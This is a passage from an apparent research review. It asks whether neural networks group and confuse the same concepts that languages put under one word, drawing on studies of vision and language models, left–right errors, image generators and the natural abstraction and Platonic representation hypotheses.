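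The models were less sensitive than people to how regular a pattern is. One way to measure regularity is to find what share of the words with the first kind of meaning, such as body parts, also have the second, such as parts of objects. People distinguished patterns of high, medium and low regularity, while the models distinguished only the low ones from the rest. Temerko and colleagues found no significant word-level correlation in French, but they had only 42 French sentences, so this is weak evidence that the models handle French differently.

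The models had therefore learned more than a list of which words have which senses. But they could have learned the pattern from other English words, without independently grasping how knees resemble parts of chairs. This is also a form of copying, and it creates another problem for the study of hair and feather. French uses the same words for the head, eyes and skin of a person and of a bird. A model could extend that pattern to hair and feathers even if no word in its training text covered both.

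### Networks trained without text

No one seems to have repeated Mathewson's comparison on a network trained only on images, but Brochhagen, Boleda and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *From language development to language evolution*. They gave a computer-vision model many pictures of each concept, averaged the resulting vectors, and tested whether visually similar concepts are more likely to share a word. Their data covered 22,379 colexifications in 1,486 languages.

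Visual similarity helped predict colexification even in a statistical model that also included word association and how closely a dictionary's hierarchy of categories links the two concepts. This makes the result harder to attribute to general relatedness, although word association was a stronger predictor than visual similarity.

The main vision model came from work on describing pictures and answering questions about them, so language may have influenced its vectors. To check, Brochhagen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model trained on a non-linguistic task, and the results were stable. This is the best direct evidence that a network can learn some of the similarities behind colexification without learning them from text. It applies only to closeness, and to concepts that people can photograph. A non-linguistic task can also depend on language indirectly, for example if it uses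 categories that people have named.

Visual similarity better predicted the mistakes young English-speaking children make, such as calling a ball an "apple". A network that learned only from images might therefore place apples and balls close together, even though languages rarely use one word for both.

Image-only training can still include words, because photographs contain signs and labels. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's DINOv3 models, which learned from images without captions or category labels. The researchers printed words on photographs and compared the vectors the models produced. In the two largest models, the nearest word to *germany* was *berlin*. For 60% of the country–capital pairs, the matching word was among the ten nearest of 1,560 candidates. The vectors for written words also resembled those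 for pictures of the objects they name.

A large image model could therefore copy some colexifications from writing. The effect is probably weak, because synonyms were among each other's ten nearest words only 6–10% of the time. The older DINOv2 models showed almost no sign of encoding what written words mean, so they would be better for a test of colexification.

*Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) reports that a network trained on unlabelled images could learn to separate objects with different English names from only a few examples. It suggests that language categories may arise partly from how easily the brain can separate objects. But the study tested only distinctions that English makes. To connect this to colexification, researchers would need to check whether pairs of concepts that many languages put under one word are harder for the network to separate.

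Researchers can also use colour to compare networks with naming. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) took a network that had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and replaced its last layer with one that sorts colours. They trained the new layer on a few narrow bands of colour, then tested it on the whole range. When they moved the training bands, the borders between categories mostly stayed in about seven places, which largely matched those of ten human observers. If the network represented colour as a continuum, the borders should have moved with the bands.

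The network had not learned colour names, so it could not have copied the borders from them directly. But the same kind of network, trained on the same pictures to tell natural scenes from artificial ones, didn't develop human-like categories. So how a network groups colours depends on its task as well as its training pictures. Some borders were also more stable than others. If the least stable were those that languages most often lack, such as the border between blue and green, that would link the network's categories to colexification.

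Networks can also put several colours under one word because they have to communicate. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had networks play a game in which they identified colours by exchanging messages. The networks invented vocabularies that balanced simplicity and accuracy much as human ones do. This depended on the messages being made of separate symbols, like words, instead of varying continuously. Two colours can therefore share a word in an efficient vocabulary even if its users can easily tell them apart.

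Evidence from monkeys suggests that seeing the same world is not enough to produce shared categories. Macaques encode colour the same way people do, but Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, found no colour categories that the monkeys shared, although one monkey had its own. They conclude that agreement on categories requires something like language. The network that de Vries and colleagues studied had learned to recognise objects from labels that people had already agreed on, which may partly explain why its colour borders resembled people's.

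## Do models' mistakes follow the same lines?

A network can represent finger and toe as similar and still name both correctly, as people do, so researchers have to look at errors to find out whether models confuse colexified concepts. Most studies of such errors are about words with several meanings, usually in English. Fewer are about concepts with separate words, such as left and right, but those studies are more relevant here because they can show a model substituting one concept for another when no shared word could have caused the mistake.

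### Meanings carried over from English

French *cravate* means a necktie and, unlike English *tie*, can't mean a cord. But when researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the word's meanings, its list included a thin cord, with an example sentence about someone using a *cravate* to pull a horse's saddle.

In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) took the 100 English words, such as *head*, *line* and *key*, that have the most meanings in the electronic dictionary WordNet. They used GPT-4o to translate each one into a single word in each of nine languages, including German, Hindi and Japanese. They then asked 16 models, in the language of the translation, for exactly five meanings of each translated word and three example sentences per meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers against a dictionary of that language. On average,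 it rejected 41% of the meanings from Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of the 16, and 20% of those from Apertus-70B, the best.

Demanding five meanings inflates these figures. The Chinese word *huǒchái*, for example, means a match for lighting fires and nothing else, so a model that has to give five meanings must invent four. If a dictionary lists *k* meanings for a word, and *k* is less than five, then even a perfect model has a rejection rate of at least

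(5 − *k*) / 5

For *huǒchái* this is 80%. If the typical word had four meanings, it would be 20%, which is what Apertus-70B scored. Models could not improve their scores by listing fewer meanings, because the researchers discarded answers without five. Badanin and colleagues therefore use the rates to rank models, not to estimate how often models misuse words in ordinary writing.

The judging also adds noise, since Gemini agreed with native speakers only about 77% of the time. The average rejection rate was about 41% in Spanish but only 19–21% in French, Italian and Portuguese, and all 16 models did badly in Spanish. Models are trained on a lot of Spanish, so a less complete dictionary seems a more likely cause than a particular weakness in Spanish. Badanin and colleagues mention this possibility, along with differences in training data and English influence on modern Spanish.

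To find out how many of the rejected meanings came from English, the researchers translated those from Llama models into English and had the judge check them against an English dictionary. About 70% were valid meanings of the original English word. The true share could be lower, because the researchers had chosen English words with many meanings and told the judge to accept close matches, so some errors with other causes would also have passed. Checking the same rejected meanings against a different ambiguous English word would show how many pass by chance.

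Still, some errors are hard to explain any other way. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in Chinese about an important football *huǒchái*. GPT-4o mini wrote in Japanese about cherry trees blossoming on the *ginkō*, which is a bank that holds money. (*Tie*, *match* and *bank* are not among the 100 words, so these examples illustrate the problem but did not contribute to the rates.)

These errors follow the colexifications of English, only some of which are shared by other languages. *Match* and *bank* are homonyms, and there is no reason for unrelated languages to put the same meanings under one word. Other errors involve more closely related meanings. For instance, GPT-4o used *agarre*, a Spanish word for a physical grip, to mean a grip on a subject, and people in many places might connect holding something with understanding it.

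The rejected meanings could therefore provide a test. If models only copy English, accidental pairings should spill as often as related ones. If models also learn which meanings go together, related pairings should spill more, especially those that CLICS records in many language families. Badanin and colleagues did not sort the errors this way.

### Words spelled alike in two languages

*Gift* means a present in English and poison in German. Words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning are called interlingual homographs, or "false friends". Cognates share their origin and meaning, like English *soup* and Spanish *sopa*.

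*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested whether five fairly small models could tell if an English word and a French, German or Spanish word had the same meaning. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy on cognates | Accuracy on homographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 22% | 90% |
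| Llama 2 | 83% | 55% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 | 94% | 29% |
| Mistral | 99% | 37% |

BLOOMZ did well on homographs only because it answered "different" most of the time. The other four models seem to have judged largely by spelling. None of them got more than 9% right on homographs with identical spellings, but they got between 24% and 85% right when the spellings differed slightly, as with English *blank* and Spanish *blanco*, depending on the model and language.

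In a second test, Tanwar and colleagues gave the models one word and two definitions. For a homograph, the wrong definition was the meaning of its lookalike in the other language. The models did about as well on homographs as on cognates, and their answers in one test did not help predict their answers in the other. So the first test's results don't mean that the models confused presents with poison. But average accuracy in the second test was only 48% to 65%, so many answers may have been guesses, which would hide a modest difference between homographs and cognates.

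In the last test, each sentence was in one language except for a single word, and the meaning that fit the context was that of the word's lookalike in the sentence's language. When a French, German or Spanish word appeared in an English sentence, Llama 3.1 gave it the meaning of its English lookalike 60–69% of the time. When an English word appeared in a sentence in one of the other languages, the model gave it the English meaning 62% of the time. The model therefore chose the English meaning more often, whether or not it fit the sentence.

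Bilingual people also have trouble with these words, but it mostly slows them down. Tanwar and colleagues describe an experiment in which German speakers read English sentences ending in a homograph, then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. They were slower when the string was a word related to the homograph's German meaning, and this interference was stronger if they had just watched a film in German. So both people and models are sensitive to the other language's meaning, though a delay in recognising a word is different from a wrong answer.

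In *When Similar Means Different*, Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026) tested newer models than Tanwar and colleagues did, using 1,858 pairs of similar Arabic and Hebrew words, including 364 false friends. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 86% of the true cognates but only 47% of the false friends. In a second task, the model had to decide whether an Arabic sentence, its Hebrew counterpart, or both used a word correctly. It answered 58% of the false-friend questions correctly, compared with about 90% of the others.

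Arabic and Hebrew writers usually leave out short vowels. When Liang and colleagues used software to add the vowel marks, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on the sentences fell from 79% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. The software may have made some mistakes, but vowel marks should normally make a word less ambiguous. A drop this large suggests that many of the errors have more to do with written forms than with concepts.

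The Arabic and Hebrew words could still help separate the effects of spelling and meaning. Some false friends have related meanings, such as Hebrew *lechem* ("bread") and Arabic *laḥm* ("meat"), which come from the same root. Others have meanings with little in common. If spelling were the only cause of errors, models should do equally badly on both kinds when the spellings are equally similar. If meaning also matters, they should do worse on the pairs with related meanings. Liang and colleagues report accuracy for false friends as a group, so their results don't show whether meaning matters.

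### Pictures that show both meanings

Image generators can draw both meanings of a word at once, an error that writers of text rarely make. For *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022), Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium". It drew both the animal and the sports equipment in 11 of 12 images. Across 17 such prompts, 164 of 204 images (80%) showed both meanings of a word.

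The researchers had picked these prompts because they caused the error. Most of the 17 words produced only one meaning on their own. The prompts usually worked by adding context for the less common meaning. For example, "a hot sports event" suggests the kind of fan who supports a team. So the 80% figure is evidence that the error was easy to provoke, but not that it was common.

White and Cotterell (2022) suggest in *Schrödinger's Bat* that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly the sum of the vectors for its meanings. A translation model given such a vector must choose one word to write, which usually commits it to one meaning, while an image generator can show two meanings in the same picture. Two networks could therefore mix a word's meanings equally in their representations, but only one would make a visible mistake.

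One of Rassin and colleagues' prompts suggests that a model can connect two concepts even when the prompt doesn't contain the word they share. They asked DALL-E 2 for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", without using the word *crane*. It drew both the bird and the machine, sometimes with a blurred border between them. It didn't do this for "a bird and a construction site". The example doesn't show whether the model learned the connection from the English word or from a real similarity, the long neck that gave the machine its name.

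The best numbers for later models come from *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 openly available image generators on 171 ambiguous English words, with one word per prompt and 50 images per word from each model. People who checked the images found both meanings in 2.9% to 7.0% of them, depending on the model. Larger models were no better or worse. These rates are much lower than DALL-E 2's, but the prompts contained no context to bring in a second meaning, so the drop doesn't measure progress.

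The rates for individual words varied enormously:

| Word | Images showing two or more meanings |
| --- | --- |
| heel | 59.5% |
| diamond | 57.4% |
| capital | 42.2% |
| bark | 9.1% |
| palm | 4.7% |
| crane | 2.5% |
| bank | 0.5% |

Two meanings of a word may blend because they are related, or because the things they name belong in the same picture. *Heel* and *diamond* have related meanings (parts of a foot and a shoe, a gem and a shape), while *bank* and *bark*, whose meanings stay apart, are textbook homonyms. But a shoe on a foot also has both kinds of heel. *Capital* can mean a city or the top of a column, and a picture of a grand city may well include columns. *Crane* has related meanings that rarely share a scene, and its rate is low. Comparing these rates with CLICS would therefore require controlling for how often two things appear together in photographs.

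Kaskov and colleagues also simulated a service that translates Russian prompts into English before generating images. They used 37 meanings for which Russian has separate words but English doesn't. Half of the images showed a meaning the user hadn't asked for. *Gvozd'*, the Russian word for the kind of nail that people hammer, produced the wrong meaning every time. Having a language model expand the Russian prompt before translation reduced the average error rate from 50% to 22%. These errors again follow English vocabulary, because the translation loses a distinction that the Russian prompt contained.

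No one seems to have published a similar count for the leading image generators of 2026. The closest study, *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), tested five models on figures of speech, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. One prompt describes an island shaped like a fat dragon standing up, and a correct image would show an island but no dragon. A language model scored each image from 0 to 3 on how well the image kept the figure of speech from appearing as an object. Across the five models, 58% of images scored 0 or 1. Current generators therefore still tend to draw too much of what a prompt mentions. This makes double meanings likely to persist too, although the evidence is indirect because a dragon in a comparison is not an ambiguous word.

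### Where closeness and colexification disagree

In nearly all of these errors, a word form links the two concepts. Concepts with separate words give a cleaner test, and the most informative pairs are those where closeness and colexification lead to different predictions.

Languages tend to give separate words to concepts that people often have to choose between in the same context. A model that learns from context has the opposite tendency, because words with the same contexts get similar vectors. If closeness causes errors, models should make more of them exactly where languages take care to avoid ambiguity:

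| Kind of pair | Example | Expected colexification | Expected errors if they follow closeness | Expected errors if they follow colexification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | three, yes | Almost none | Very few | Very few |
| Moderately related | calf, cattle | Most frequent | Some | Most frequent |
| Opposites | left, right | Less frequent | Frequent | Less frequent |
| Members of one category | Tuesday, Thursday | Less frequent | Frequent | Less frequent |

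Unrelated pairs are useless for telling the two apart, although they are what many studies use for comparison. Opposites are the most useful.

The last row is less certain because categories differ. Fingers and toes also belong to one category, but they often share a word, probably because context usually makes clear which is meant. Indonesian uses *adik* for a younger sibling of either sex and *kakak* for an older one, although brother and sister seem like a pair that languages should keep apart.

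Such cases are also awkward to count. In CLICS⁴, Tjuka and colleagues split "brother" into four concepts, according to whether he is older or younger than his sibling and whether that sibling is male or female. They split "sister" the same way, so the pair of brother and sister becomes 16 pairs. *Adik* covers four of these, *kakak* covers another four, and neither covers the remaining eight. Whether Indonesian counts as colexifying brother and sister depends on how a researcher combines the 16 pairs.

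### Left and right

Models that answer questions about images often get left and right wrong. Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LRR-Bench* with artificial images, which the models could not have seen in training. People were nearly perfect on every task. Models matched them only on the two easiest, and even the best models scored close to zero on several others. But some tasks involved movement and rotation in three dimensions, so a low score could have many causes besides mixing up left and right.

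*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that in 64–93% of the errors on left–right and up–down questions, depending on the model, the answer stayed the same whichever object the question was about. If a photograph showed a cup to the left of a plate, for example, the model would answer "left" for both the cup and the plate. A model that had swapped the two concepts would instead answer "right" for the cup and "left" for the plate, which would be wrong but consistent.

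Such a model has failed to connect the direction to the right object, or has fallen back on a favourite answer. On a standard set of spatial questions, 64% of the errors matched the answer the model gave when shown a blank image. This is only weak evidence for favourites, because correct answers usually matched the blank-image answer about as often. The clear exception was the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which tends to answer "left". On left–right questions, 93% of its errors matched its blank-image answer, compared with 63% of its correct answers.

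The part of the model that processes the image seems to distinguish left from right. When the researchers edited only its information about position, to mimic a mirrored picture, most of the models' answers changed accordingly. *Readout Blindness* (2026) also reports that image encoders retain information about direction that the full models' scores don't reflect. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small models from scratch on one-dimensional images of one or two objects. The models learned left and right, and applied them correctly to pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. They relied partly on combining information about what an object is and where it is, and did worse when the researchers removed that combination.

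Language models also make these errors when they work from text alone. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes models that had to use written descriptions to work out where objects were. They consistently told up from down, but often said an object was on the left when it was on the right. One Qwen model made this mistake more often than it said an object was on the right when it was on the left.

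Models have more trouble with left and right than with up and down, although both pairs are opposites that fit the same sentences. Turning around swaps left and right but not up and down, so a model may have to keep track of which way someone is facing to answer a question about left and right. The errors therefore depend on how much the model has to work out, as well as on how similar the two concepts are.

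Negation raises a similar problem, because "a man with a hat" and "a man without a hat" contain nearly the same words. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, Stable Image Ultra scored 45 out of 100 on prompts with negation, compared with 62 overall. Nano Banana Pro scored 86 on negation and 93 overall. The stronger model had a smaller gap, so at least some of these errors appear to become less common as models improve. However, these errors concern whether something should be present, not which of two concepts the prompt names.

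Models make more errors on left and right than one would expect if their mistakes simply followed colexification. This fits the predictions based on closeness but only weakly supports them. None of these studies gave the same models equally difficult questions about moderately related pairs, such as calf and cattle, so the errors may show only that spatial questions are hard.

### Comparing errors with CLICS

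To make the comparison properly, researchers would need to know which concepts a model puts in place of which others. A confusion matrix records this. Each row is the correct answer, each column is the answer that the model gave, and each cell counts how often the two occurred together. Here is an invented example, in which a model names 100 pictures of each body part:

| Picture shows | Model says "finger" | Model says "toe" | Model says "knee" |
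| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finger | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Toe | 18 | 80 | 2 |
| Knee | 4 | 1 | 95 |

The correct answers are on the diagonal, and every other cell counts errors. The model labels 18 toes as fingers but only 3 fingers as toes. CLICS has a single count for each pair of concepts, because sharing a word has no direction, so a researcher would have to combine the two cells for each pair. Averaging them gives an error rate of 10.5% for finger and toe, compared with 1.5% for toe and knee.

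The "finger" column is also high for knees, which suggests that this model outputs "finger" whenever it is uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's tendency to output "left" would similarly raise the "left" column. Researchers would need to adjust for such biases before comparing the matrix with colexification frequency.

No study seems to have correlated a model's confusion matrix with CLICS frequencies. Liang and colleagues publish confusion matrices, but the rows are kinds of word pair, such as cognates and false friends, so they can't show whether a model confuses bread with meat.

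Strong models rarely mix up simple concepts, so a confusion matrix for hundreds of concepts would be mostly zeros. For language models, researchers could get more information by recording probabilities as well as answers. They could write passages that describe a toe without naming it, leave a gap for the word, and measure how much probability the model assigns to *finger*. If a model gives *toe* 95% and *finger* 4%, its answer is correct, but *finger* is its most likely mistake.

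Comparing the errors with people's would help to explain them. Even if a model and a person are equally accurate, they may fail on different pictures. Researchers can measure how far their failures coincide with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, a person and a model "agree" on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of pictures and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 would mean that knowing which pictures confuse people doesn't help predict which ones confuse the model. Kappa doesn't reflect what the wrong answers were, so researchers would also need to compare the two confusion matrices.

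A model could make human-like mistakes that don't follow colexification. For instance, an image classifier might mix up apples and balls because they look alike, as small children do.

The most informative test would compare all four kinds of pair in one experiment, with equally difficult questions and equally common words. If the model made more errors on Tuesday and Thursday than on calf and cattle, closeness in context would better explain its errors. If it made more on calf and cattle, even though Tuesday and Thursday were closer together in its representations, that would be direct evidence that it confuses the concepts that human languages put under one word.

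## Does the evidence support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

If neural networks and unrelated languages link the same concepts, one explanation is that the world makes those links easy to find. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a broader claim of this kind. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of one part of the world that keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. For example, a gear contains many atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries like this, and that a wide range of learners arrive at roughly the same ones.

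It combines three claims:

- The world allows compact summaries. For most things, a small amount of information is enough to predict their effects far away.
- Learners converge. People, neural networks and other learners find about the same summaries.
- Human concepts are among these summaries.

The main evidence for compact summaries is that science works, since physicists could predict very little if they had to keep track of every atom. Studies of neural networks, which bear on the other two claims, provide good evidence that networks trained on human data learn similar relations between concepts, and that many of these relations match human ones. The evidence that this would happen without human data is much weaker. Very little research tests whether networks and people draw the boundaries between concepts in the same places, although that is the part of the hypothesis closest to colexification.

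### Natural latents

A latent is something a learner infers rather than observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when one learner can be sure that another learner's latents contain its own.

Suppose a bag holds three coins, which land heads 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Someone picks one at random and flips it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Which coin it is counts as a natural latent, because it meets two conditions:

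- **Mediation.** Once you know which coin it is, the morning flips are no further help in predicting the afternoon ones.
- **Redundancy.** You could work out which coin it is, almost without error, from either the morning or the afternoon flips alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are the two sets of flips and Λ is the latent, the conditions are

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

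Here H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one set of flips, and ε is a small permitted error. Other ways of summarising the flips meet only one condition:

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which coin it is | Yes | Yes |
| Exact number of heads in the morning | Yes | No |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Yes |

Nobody could recover the exact number of morning heads from the afternoon flips. Either set shows clearly whether the coin favours heads, but that fact leaves out some of the information the two sets share. If the morning had about 900 heads, the afternoon will probably have about 900 too, rather than 800.

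Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the flips, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can always compute her latent from Bob's, whichever such latent he has, if and only if hers is natural. Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, it must contain any information that the two sets of flips share. If Alice's latent is redundant, both sets contain it, so Bob's latent must contain it too. Conversely, Bob's latent could be all the morning flips or all the afternoon flips, so Alice can always compute hers only if she could compute it from either set. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept.

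The theorem does not show that everyday concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some systems have no natural latents. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Wentworth and Lorell expect that learners with limited capacity will often find natural latents, but this is an intuition they have not proved.

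Where a natural boundary falls can also depend on how much information the learner has. In the coin example, with only ten flips in each set, the best guess between the 90% coin and the 80% coin would be right about 68% of the time, so the coin's identity would no longer be redundant. Whether the coin favours heads would then come close to meeting both conditions. Similarly, a learner with detailed information might need separate concepts for fingers and toes, while one with less information might do better with the single concept "digit".

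### Agreement on similarity, disagreement on boundaries

When unrelated languages use one word for finger and toe, this is evidence that many people find the two concepts related. It doesn't show where either concept ends, because two learners can agree on every similarity and still draw different boundaries.

Suppose two learners see six evenly spaced shades from green to blue, numbered 1 to 6. Both treat the distance between two shades as the difference between their numbers, so they agree about all 15 pairs. One learner calls shades 1 to 3 green and the rest blue, while the other calls only shades 1 and 2 green. They would get a perfect score on any test that compares their distances or nearest neighbours, even though they disagree about shade 3.

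If the shades were instead at 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, both learners would probably put the boundary in the gap. So how well similarity determines the boundaries depends on whether the world has gaps. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that no two of them are arbitrarily close. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, and some people may distinguish more kinds of it than others, but two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow should not have slightly different ones. He argues that people can learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among a vast number of nearly identical meanings.

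Colexification can be compatible with the hypothesis. Finger, toe and digit could all be natural abstractions, with languages differing only in which of them have their own words. A concept whose boundary lies in a slightly different place in every language would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

CLICS cannot supply that evidence, because it records which listed concepts a word covers but not where the word stops applying. If two languages' words for "bottle" covered slightly different ranges of containers, their entries would look the same. Barbara Malt's research, cited in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023), found that languages label containers in substantially different ways. This may be hard for the hypothesis to explain, or containers may be an exception, because people can make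 them in any shape, including shapes that fall between the usual kinds.

### Image models and text models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) presents the best-known evidence for convergence. It found that as image models and language models get larger, the distances between their representations of the same items become more similar across models. The paper proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea it names after Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

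Their main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched:

score = (number of shared neighbours) / 10

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one pair of models. On average, the two models shared 13.5% of each item's neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance. That is far more agreement than chance would explain, but most of each item's neighbours were still different.

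Several later studies ask what exactly the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to meaning. Some similarity measures rise automatically when the vectors have more dimensions. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score they find. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model to break the pairing between images and captions, and found a score *c* that shuffled data rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score:

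calibrated score = (real score − *c*) / (1 − *c*), or 0 if the real score is below *c*

After this correction, the same items were still neighbours in different models. But larger models were mostly no longer more alike than smaller ones on measures that compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original measure but enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. Agreement between image and text models on an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. With millions of candidates, a vision model may match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between image and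 text models hardly changed as the collection grew.

Image and text models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Missing information in captions explains only part of the difference. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also averaged the vectors in each category and compared only the distances between categories. Even then, image and text models had a rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

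Researchers still disagree about whether models converge on the whole arrangement of items. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that models agree on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, and disagree mainly about distances. For each model, they linked all the items into one network with the smallest total length, then compared the links. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links that image and text models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the original one. They also found that the correction Gröger and colleagues used could have removed a real trend, and concluded that the question remains unsettled.

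All these studies support the claim that learners converge for broad groups of concepts. They do not show whether image models place finger closer to toe than to knee, which is a much finer question. A mismatch between images and text does not contradict the theorem about natural latents, because it applies only to learners that make the same predictions about the same observations. A model that has seen only captions, for example, may have nothing from which to infer a car's pose.

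Even where models agree, they may do so for some reason other than having discovered the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. It points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that each event produces exactly one observation in each medium, and that each observation comes from exactly one event. Any two things would then occur together equally often in pictures and in text. The assumption is false, since the caption "a red car" fits countless photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, although the shuffling test should remove much of that.

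### Models that each learned one language

A better test of copying uses models each trained on only one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models of this kind, called Goldfish, in nine languages. The models had the same design but separate training texts, vocabularies and parameters. At most 0.1% of the training text for the non-English models was in English.

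They gave the models translations of the same sentences and measured how similarly each pair of models arranged them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer matched. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. More training data and greater similarity between the languages both made the models more alike. The score was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

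A single rotation lined up most of the sentences. The nearest vector in the other model was the correct translation 0.2% of the time before the rotation and 89% of the time after it. The same thing happened in the earlier toy example, where the arrangements from two training runs matched after a quarter turn.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's vectors. They gave the German model a prompt about the capital of one country, but replaced its vector for that country with the English model's rotated vector for a different country. In 85% of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital of the inserted country. The figure was 98% when the inserted vector came from the German model, and about 50% for random vectors. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the inserted vector changed the model's predictions.

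Two studies disagree about whether vectors inserted from one model can steer another model's predictions without a fitted rotation. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026), which also used Goldfish models, reports that they did. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, unrotated vectors did worse than chance. The result from Zhou and colleagues is easier to explain, since there is no obvious reason for separately trained models to use the same directions for the same things. But both studies found that the models arrange sentences in similar ways.

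These results are good evidence that models can converge without sharing a vocabulary or learning each other's languages. They also fit with *Double Trouble*, where learning a second language moved English concepts only slightly more than retraining did. They are weaker evidence about individual concepts, since two models might both represent a sentence as being about medicine but represent "toe" somewhat differently. When Zhou and colleagues compared matching words within the sentences instead of whole sentences, the average similarity fell to 0.38, still well above the 0.03 for shuffled data.

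Goldfish models exist for 350 languages, so they are well suited to studying colexification. Researchers could choose languages that have separate words for finger and toe, and check whether each model places the two closer together than it places toe and knee. A model trained only on such a language could not have learned the closeness from a shared word like Spanish *dedo*, which means both finger and toe. No one seems to have tried this.

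### How human the shared concepts are

Networks could all converge on concepts that differ from human ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested this by giving language models descriptions instead of words. A model might read "Earth's natural satellite" and have to answer *moon*. After 24 examples, Llama 3 70B gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the vector the model computed for each description as the model's representation of the concept.

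Among 67 models, those that did well on this task arranged the concepts in similar ways, while those that did badly differed from the good ones and from each other. The arrangement also resembled human judgments. Llama's vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of concepts were, compared with 0.46 for fastText. In another test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the one that didn't belong. Llama's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for fastText and 33% for guessing. Llama had learned only from text, so this suggests text contains a good deal of information about how people see objects.

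Using descriptions would also let researchers compare two concepts that a language colexifies, or puts under one word. In Spanish, *dedo* is the right answer for a description of either a finger or a toe, but the model can compute a different vector for each description.

The evidence is less favourable for abstract concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models a task that psychologists had given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, such as *art*, the model listed four related properties or situations. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. They then checked whether the models gave each kind of answer for the same nouns as people did.

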